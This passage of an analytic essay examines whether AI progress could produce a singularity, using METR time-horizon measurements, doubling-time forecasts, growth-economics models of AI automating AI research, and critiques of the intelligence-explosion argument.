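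The last two curves are so close to the hyperbola over the whole period with data that the data cannot distinguish between them, yet only the hyperbola implies a date. The curves diverge widely within a few decades after that period.

These trends support the accelerating-change premise better than lists of milestones do, because the quantities are measurable and nobody had to judge their importance. However, they cover only a handful of devices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes exponential trends as surprisingly common, but it also quotes writers who infer that medicine must be on an exponential path because almost every part of it is now an information technology. That doesn't follow, because a hospital's computers can get much faster without its patients being cured any faster.

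### How METR measures AI systems

Computing power does not measure how capable an AI system is. Test scores are a more direct measure, but they are hard to extend into the future. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it.

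METR, a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, found a way to put easy and hard tests on the same scale. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The tasks are mostly in software, from steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for a full day. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

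chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, s controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If H is 16 hours, METR predicts that the model will complete half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model may take more or less time than the person.

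| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Most of these rounded figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which notes that METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's task suite contains few tasks long enough to defeat the newest models, so METR can tell that a model is better than its predecessors but not by how much. METR also had to estimate the human time for some of the longest tasks instead of measuring it. In May 2026, METR warned on the page with its latest figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier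 AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) explains that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed.

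The horizons of models released since then are estimated from other scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes how Benjamin Todd used an index from the AI company Anthropic to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

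### What sped up, and when

People cite METR's chart for three different claims: that AI capability is growing, that its growth rate rose around 2024, and that the growth rate is still rising. Only the third would support a finite-time singularity, which requires the growth rate to keep rising.

Few people dispute that AI capability is growing. Even Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the claims made for language models, accepts in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos is very good at coding compared with earlier models.

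There is also good evidence that time horizons began growing faster around 2024. METR originally estimated that they had doubled every seven months since 2019, while most estimates for the recent period are between three and four and a half months. However, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Once a model can do the shortest of these tasks, a small improvement is enough for it to do the longest, so its measured horizon rises sharply. GPT-4 was at the bottom of that range and o1 was just above the top, so some of the rapid growth between 2023 and the end of 2024 may be due to how horizons are measured.

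The speed-up still appears if we start after that range. The horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time was still just under five months.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows the same trend. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. The horizon would therefore double every four months at 15 points a year, and every seven or eight months at the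 earlier pace.

Epoch's index gives little sign that progress is still accelerating. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, close to the rate since 2024. METR's series is inconclusive because the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

The best evidence for a continuing rise comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR spent 11 weeks examining the data and estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the test scores included three models better than any the public has seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models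 can argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models don't fit that account.

However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and Naam notes that part of the company's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. A single doubling of pace at one company also doesn't show that growth keeps speeding up. To show that, METR would need to find another rise after it, preferably at other companies too.

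Some of the increase since 2024 may also be temporary. AI companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks and learn from success. That share can rise quickly while it is small, but it can't exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the companies' total.

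### From a time horizon to a date

Turning METR's chart into a forecast requires choosing the time horizon at which the transformation begins. A popular choice is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

At METR's original doubling time of seven months, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year in 49 months, in 2030. At four months per doubling, it would take 28 months, until mid-2028, and at METR's 89 days per doubling, 20 months, until late 2027. All three rates come from the same kind of data and differ mainly in which years and tasks they include.

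The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Mythos at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, a forecaster who wants 80 percent reliability has to wait at least two more doublings. Marcus calls 50 percent a low bar and points out that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent, but METR's curve allows a rough guess. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of H, then s is 1, and the chance of success is 99 percent only for tasks 99 times shorter than H, which would be about ten minutes for Mythos. Reaching a working year at 99 percent would then take between six and seven more doublings than at 50 percent, which nearly doubles the wait.

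Measurements of real work can give a much lower starting point. Naam calculates from company data that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
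|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR tasks, 50 percent) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours (METR tasks, 80 percent) | 9.0 | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks, 80 percent) | 12.9 | 38 months | 51 months | 90 months |

The nine dates run from late 2027 to spring 2034, counting the first two rows from March 2026 and the last row from October 2026. Each date depends on growth staying exponential and on the threshold being correct. If AI had to complete tasks ten times as long before society changed, each date would be 10 to 23 months later.

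Exponential forecasts can also be too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Mythos passed 15 soon afterwards.

### Doublings that get shorter

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 that gave METR's trend a central role. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last, rather than simply extending the trend at a constant rate.

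Suppose that the next doubling takes T months and that each later one is shorter by a fraction f. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + T(1 − f) + T(1 − f)² + ... = T/f

If T is 4 months and f is a tenth, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth with b at about 0.15, and T/f is the time until the horizon becomes infinite, as 1/(b·g) was for population and output. Seven doublings take 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant doubling time.

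The time until the singularity is T/f, where T is the current doubling time and f is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. It doesn't depend on the current time horizon. With the same T and f, a model that can do 16-minute tasks and one that can do 16-hour tasks both reach an infinite time horizon in 40 months. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes instead of METR's 16 hours delays the date when AI can do tasks that take a person a working year by only 9 months, compared with 24 months if the doubling time is constant. So once a forecaster has assumed that doublings shorten, evidence about what AI can do today has little effect on the date. The date depends mostly on f, which is very hard to measure. If f is 5 percent, the singularity is 80 months away, and if f is 15 percent, it is 27 months away.

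We can't determine f from the observed speed-up. If each doubling were 10 percent shorter than the last, the doubling time would fall from seven months to four over about five doublings. A single drop from seven months to four, with steady growth before and after, would look much the same in data this noisy. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on computers, and METR's series covers only seven years.

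There is still a good argument that the doubling time will shrink. Skilled people can carry on with a project for years by planning it, checking their work and correcting mistakes. An AI system that did all of this as well as they do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite even though its ability was only human. If AI ever reaches that level, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time must give a date that is too late, because the horizon it projects never becomes infinite. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers early evidence for this argument. It reports that the main weakness of AI agents was in stringing actions together, more than in carrying out single steps. An agent that overcame this weakness would improve on all long tasks at once.

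This makes an infinite time horizon much less absurd than infinite economic output. It does not show that doubling times have already begun to shorten, or by how much. They could stay at four months until AI handled month-long projects and then shrink quickly, or they could lengthen first because long projects need kinds of judgment that are difficult to train. Naam argues that the original AI 2027 curve was far too steep because it had AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, more than 100 times longer than those he finds in real research. He grants that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between tests and real work. Its forecasts have since been revised.

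### From capability to society

METR wrote in 2025 that capabilities were rising very rapidly "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. Models that could do hour-long programming tasks still couldn't reliably work as remote executive assistants.

The kind of task explains much of the difference. METR needed tasks that a computer could score, which excludes most work where people disagree about what counts as a good result. Witkin adds that the tasks seldom involve other people or agents, scarce resources, or mistakes with serious consequences, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Naam mentions a possible tenfold gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field. If the gap were the same for every task, it would shift METR's line by a little over three doublings without changing its slope.

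Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI could improve much faster on such tasks than on others. METR looked for this gap in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to do next is closer to these tasks than to programming, and AI would have to do it to replace researchers.

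OpenAI's records of its own research give a more balanced picture. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly two to four hours, whereas METR's tests half a year earlier had put that level at 16 hours or more. Agents still did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that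 runs finished models.

A forecaster could use any of these series, but none shows where a transformation would start. A working year, or 2,000 hours, is a round number that is easy to picture. An AI system with that time horizon on software tasks might automate most programming and leave construction, medicine and government much as they were, or it might speed up research enough to change all three within a few years. Anthropic has set its own threshold, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, and has tied stricter security measures to it. That threshold is useful for deciding when to protect a model, but it concerns only the speed of AI research. To predict when changes would follow outside the laboratory, a forecaster also needs a theory of how much output rises when research speeds up and what else would hold growth back.

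## What growth theory says about research done by machines

Growth economists have long studied how research effort becomes technology and how technology becomes output. Their equations describe what would follow if AI could design better AI, which gives the transformative-technology premise a mechanism. The equations also specify how strong that mechanism must be for the premise to hold, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether it is strong enough.

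### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

Good argued that once machines surpassed people at designing machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) answers that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input becomes a bottleneck.

An example shows the gap in the argument. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, which designs one 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never reaches 22 percent.

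David Chalmers tried to close the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design another that improves on it by at least 10 percent, and after 25 such generations intelligence is more than ten times its starting level. In support, Chalmers observed that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, although the difference in their abilities was fairly small.

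The thesis concerns generations of machines but doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each one takes a year, a steady gain of 10 percent per generation is ordinary exponential growth at 10 percent a year. Chalmers's premises do contain phrases such as "before long", but for the arrival of human-level AI he allowed this to mean "within centuries".

### The returns condition

Economists usually write research as

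dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, λ would be 1, but some duplicate one another's work, so it is probably lower. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further progress. Better instruments and software raise φ, while running out of easy discoveries lowers it, possibly below zero.

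If φ is below 1, technology keeps growing exponentially only as long as research effort does, and its long-run growth rate is λ/(1 − φ) times that of effort. This ratio is called the returns to research. When it is 2, each doubling of effort eventually doubles technology twice.

Now let machines do all the research, and suppose that research effort rises in proportion to the technology. This would happen if every doubling in the efficiency of AI software let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

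dA/dt = δ·A^(λ+φ)

up to a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to λ + φ − 1, so growth speeds up only if λ + φ exceeds 1. As long as φ is below 1, that is the same condition as returns to research above 1. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

| | λ + φ = 1.2 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.15 times |
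| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Time to infinity | 7.7 | never | never |

If the sum is 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about eight times as long as the first. If it is 0.8, technology never stops improving, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Steady exponential growth requires either a sum of exactly 1 or people who keep adding computers. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues call exponential growth from a loop with fixed inputs a "knife-edge." They call the case where the sum is above 1 self-sustaining acceleration.

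An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, a constant number of researchers would make ever slower percentage progress, but λ + φ is 1.2, which is above 1. So refuting the intelligence explosion requires evidence that φ is below 1 − λ, not just below 1.

### Measured returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on returns to research. It compares research effort with results in several industries. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

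Thorstad uses the chip figure as evidence against a singularity. But over those four decades transistor density doubled more than 20 times, while the 18-fold growth in research effort amounts to about four doublings, so the returns to research were around five doublings of density per doubling of effort. If the number of researchers had grown with the power of the chips, as a population of machine researchers might, effort would have risen about three-millionfold. The calculation overstates the returns because it leaves out the rising cost of factories, but it would have to overstate them fivefold for the true figure to be 1.

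For research across the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply returns of about a third when λ is 1, far below the threshold that chip-making meets. Whether AI software, the field that matters most for Good's argument, meets the threshold remains an open question.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated returns for software and found values above and below 1, with the chess program Stockfish slightly below. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave a probability of about 60 percent that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into one.

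The range is wide largely because nobody measures the progress of algorithms directly. Researchers usually calculate how much AI has improved, subtract the part they attribute to more computing power, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this remainder from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year when every part of AI development is included. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume, returns could range from about 0.4 to 2.1.

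The value of λ is just as uncertain for machines. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites evidence from groups of AI agents suggesting that adding agents helps them solve many problems quickly but does much less to help them solve harder ones. The gains often shrink fast and may stop. Naam warns that the experimental data are limited, but if he is right, the common picture of a million copied researchers greatly overstates what copying can do.

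### Restoring the loop that population growth broke

In Kremer's account of history, more people had more ideas, and those ideas fed more people, until richer families began to have fewer children. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises Davidson's 2021 report, in which AI systems take the place of people in that loop, so that more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. Companies can build machines as fast as they can pay for them, and rising incomes don't reduce the number of machines. Davidson gave a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100. At that growth rate, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

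Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the argument in terms of returns to scale. Suppose that AI can do any work a person can. Labour then becomes something a firm can accumulate by reinvesting its output, as it accumulates buildings, and output follows

Y = A·K^β

where K is the stock of all machines, including AI workers. If natural resources don't limit production, β is 1, and doubling K doubles Y. Some of that output pays for research, which raises A, so doubling everything more than doubles output and growth accelerates.

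A fixed supply of land or minerals lowers β. Combining this equation with the one for research gives a condition for accelerating growth:

β + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

This condition is much easier to meet than returns above 1. With returns of a third, the rough figure for the whole American economy, growth accelerates as long as β is above two-thirds, meaning that land and other fixed resources account for less than a third of production. Their share in rich countries is well below that, so an economy of machines could grow explosively even if AI research on its own would have slowed down.

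The condition is easier to meet because it depends on a stronger assumption, that AI replaces people throughout the economy, including in mines, chip factories and building sites. An AI that did all AI research and nothing else would leave β close to its present value of about a third, because most production would still need people.

Erdil and Besiroglu also gave an argument for explosive growth that does not depend on increasing returns. If firms can build AI workers cheaply and quickly, the stock of labour can grow very fast. They then assessed nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. Even so, they concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. One of their reservations is that some economists credit institutions such as property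 rights with much of past growth, and adding workers does not automatically improve institutions.

### Weak links

The equations above treat research or production as a single activity. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide it into many tasks, which machines take over one by one. They argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

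The limit depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if production needs tasks in fixed proportions and higher if an abundance of one can make up for a shortage of another. When the elasticity is one half, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If legs that took a fifth of the travel time become instantaneous, the journey takes four-fifths as long and the average speed rises by a quarter. Similarly, making tasks worth a fifth of output free raises output by only a quarter. The table gives the largest possible increase for other cases.

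| Elasticity of substitution | A fifth of output becomes free | Half becomes free | 99 percent becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.25 times | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 16 times | 100 million times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These figures hold the amount of every other task constant. If everyone whose work was no longer needed moved to the remaining tasks, output in the journey example would rise by 56 percent instead of 25. Either way, with an elasticity below 1, even unlimited progress on some tasks yields a limited gain.

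Farming became vastly more productive, and food became so cheap that farming now makes up only a small part of spending in rich countries. In the same way, the tasks machines do best come to make up a smaller share of the economy, so average growth depends increasingly on the tasks that improve slowly. Aghion and his co-authors show that steady automation can therefore produce steady growth for a very long time.

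*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, applies the idea to the American economy, calling the slowly improving tasks "weak links". In their model, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and growth accelerates over the next 75 years. But output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

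Research also has weak links. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI developer whose computing costs come from two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further barely lowers the total. Some parts of AI development are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a time and then slows until machines can help with the steps holding it back.

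Weak links are a strong argument against explosive growth from partial automation, but a much weaker one against growth from complete automation. In the last column of the table, at an elasticity of one half, raising automation from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the limit from 100 times to 1,000 times, and at 100 percent there is no limit. Jones and Tonetti's slow path assumes that people keep some tasks for decades. If AI learned to do those tasks sooner, output would rise sooner, so a date calculated from their model depends largely on when AI is assumed to be able to do the hardest tasks.

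### Nordhaus's tests

Most of these quantities are hard to measure in advance, but William Nordhaus looked for their effects in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that an explosion driven by information technology requires information to substitute easily for other inputs. In that case, computing's share of the economy should grow as its price falls. Without easy substitution, the share should shrink, as food's did.

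From this he derived seven tests and applied them mainly to American data. Two supported an approaching singularity, because capital's share of income had been rising, as had information technology's share of capital. The other five failed, including the tests for faster productivity growth and for faster accumulation of capital relative to output. If the trends behind the two passing tests continued at the same rate, a singularity would still be about a century or more away.

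Nordhaus's tests are valuable because he stated in advance what would count as evidence, which compilers of milestones have never done. His data predate large language models, and the companies that build these models have since spent enormous sums on chips and data centres. That spending raises information technology's share of capital, so an economy can now pass one of the tests more easily even if the investment has not raised productivity. Faster productivity growth is the more informative test, and an economy could pass it only after the technology had spread widely.

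An explosion inside AI companies might not affect Nordhaus's tests until late. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, especially since computers can check the results of much work on algorithms. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that the economy was not near a singularity when Nordhaus wrote, but weaker evidence about the software loop.

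### Thorstad and Walsh

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most thorough philosophical case against the growth assumptions. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives four reasons to expect the opposite: ideas become harder to find, any process with many steps runs into bottlenecks, physical resources are finite, and large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance.

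The objection that ideas become harder to find is weaker than it seems, because returns to chip research were high even as this happened. Bottlenecks are a better objection, for the same reasons that apply to weak links. Physical limits exist, but they constrain a forecast only if they are close to present technology. A limit a million times above today's AI would allow about 20 doublings before it had any effect.

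Thorstad's evidence on computing power includes chess, where exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear growth in playing strength. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and the same history can be described as either linear or exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on capability by the effect of capability on research effort. Changing the scale used to measure capability raises one effect and lowers the other, so their product stays the same. Chess ratings also don't measure how much research a better AI produces, which is the relevant quantity here.

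Thorstad is more persuasive about the arguments for a singularity. He objects that Chalmers's comparison with Turing concerns a small range of ability near the human level, while the singularity requires growth to continue far beyond it. Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence would grow at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. Bostrom's case for rapid growth depends on recalcitrance staying low, and Thorstad finds little evidence that it would. The same objection applies to anyone who picks a value of φ without measuring it. Thorstad therefore shows that advocates had not established the growth they needed, though he doesn't show that returns are below 1.

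Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, offers six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). A dog with a faster brain still could not play chess, so faster computers alone may not produce intelligence. Human intelligence may not be a special tipping point. Doing tasks well is different from improving one's ability to do them. Improvements may bring diminishing returns, and intelligence may have fundamental limits. Some problems become exponentially harder as they get bigger, so even exponentially faster machines make only slow progress on them.

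Walsh's distinction between doing tasks and improving at them is the most important of these, because Good assumed the two were linked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a practical version of the same problem, which is that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that hold development back. One reply is that AI research is a collection of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and that developers can train AI on each of them. This answers the objection for tasks that developers can score, but is less convincing for the choice of what to study next.

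The point about the dog applies to Moore's law more than to AI research, since researchers improve algorithms as well as speed. Exponentially hard problems would matter a great deal if AI had to solve them exactly. A computer that finds the best route through a list of towns by checking every route must be more than 20 times faster to handle a twenty-first town in the same time. Delivery companies use approximate methods and get routes that are nearly as good, and AI research may also need only good solutions. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy went through all six objections and reached conclusions similar to Walsh's, but thought a singularity considerably more likely.

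### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists from universities and research organisations, went on to ask whether the loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. For it to be so, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from better algorithms

They set the returns at 1 and measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.7 has raised scores by about 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 are one point apart, for example, so Anthropic's researchers would need to have gotten at least 15 percent more done with Opus 4.8.

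They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but are getting stronger.

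The loop would have been self-sustaining over the whole period only if AI had made the researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would amount to only about 4 percent per point. Writing code is also only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than an engineer's coding speed.

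But different inputs could easily change this conclusion. If the efficiency of algorithms grows tenfold a year, the paper's highest estimate, and research effort still only triples, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed. The 9 percent is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, and the loop has already crossed the original threshold.

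Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central numbers imply that it falls short by a factor of less than 2. Such different results from much the same companies suggest that any estimate of the loop's strength could be off by a factor of several. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their algorithms improve.

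The strength of the software loop also does not include the effect of investment. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. When Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop, they add its strength to that of the software loop, so the total can exceed 1 even when neither loop does alone. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build factories and power stations, and it can stall if communities reject them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

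### A burst of progress without an explosion

On 28 September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper warning that machines doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers consider the evidence preliminary, but they think the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

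The warning contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a huge workforce of machines would speed up research at once, and the second is that research would then keep getting faster. The initial jump depends only on λ, while continuing acceleration requires λ + φ to be above 1.

If automation multiplies research effort by 1,000, progress becomes 1,000^λ times as fast, which is 1,000 times if λ is 1, about 30 times if λ is 0.5, and only 4 times if λ is 0.2. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, describes one of the paper's scenarios, in which a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. Fitting that year into three weeks would require research to run about 17 times as fast, and so a λ of at least 0.4, if nothing else held it back. Naam's evidence on groups of agents suggests that λ could well be lower. Computing power for experiments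 might also fail to keep up with a thousandfold increase in researchers.

If λ is high enough, growth that eventually fades can still be transformative, and a forecaster who asks only whether the loop is self-sustaining would miss this case. For example, when λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, their sum is 0.8 and there is no explosion. A thousandfold jump in research effort initially makes progress about 30 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 15 percent longer than the last, so progress returns to its old pace after about 25 doublings. Those 25 doublings take only as long as six or seven did before the jump.

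No one knows whether 25 doublings of AI software are possible, because that depends on how far present methods are from their limits. Better software may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only with a great deal of computing power. If so, a burst of new ideas would have little effect until new data centres were built.

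Changes outside AI would take longer still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), another Forethought study, distinguishes an explosion in AI capability from a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion". In its central scenario, a century of progress happens in a decade. That would require machines to speed up research in fields such as medicine and materials, where experiments often take a fixed amount of time, and factories to then build what the research produces.

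### Why the equations don't give a date

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". A growth law requires values for λ and φ, and close to the threshold small differences in their values have enormous effects. The table gives the time from the day machines take over all AI research to the finite-time singularity, assuming that software efficiency is then doubling every seven and a half months, or tripling every year.

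| λ + φ | Time to infinity after the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 2 years |
| 1.2 | about 5 years |
| 1.05 | about 18 years |
| 1 or below | never |

Estimates of the returns to software research are compatible with every row. All the times start from the day machines take over the research, and the equation doesn't include that date. If the takeover happened ten years later, every date would move back ten years without any change in the exponents.

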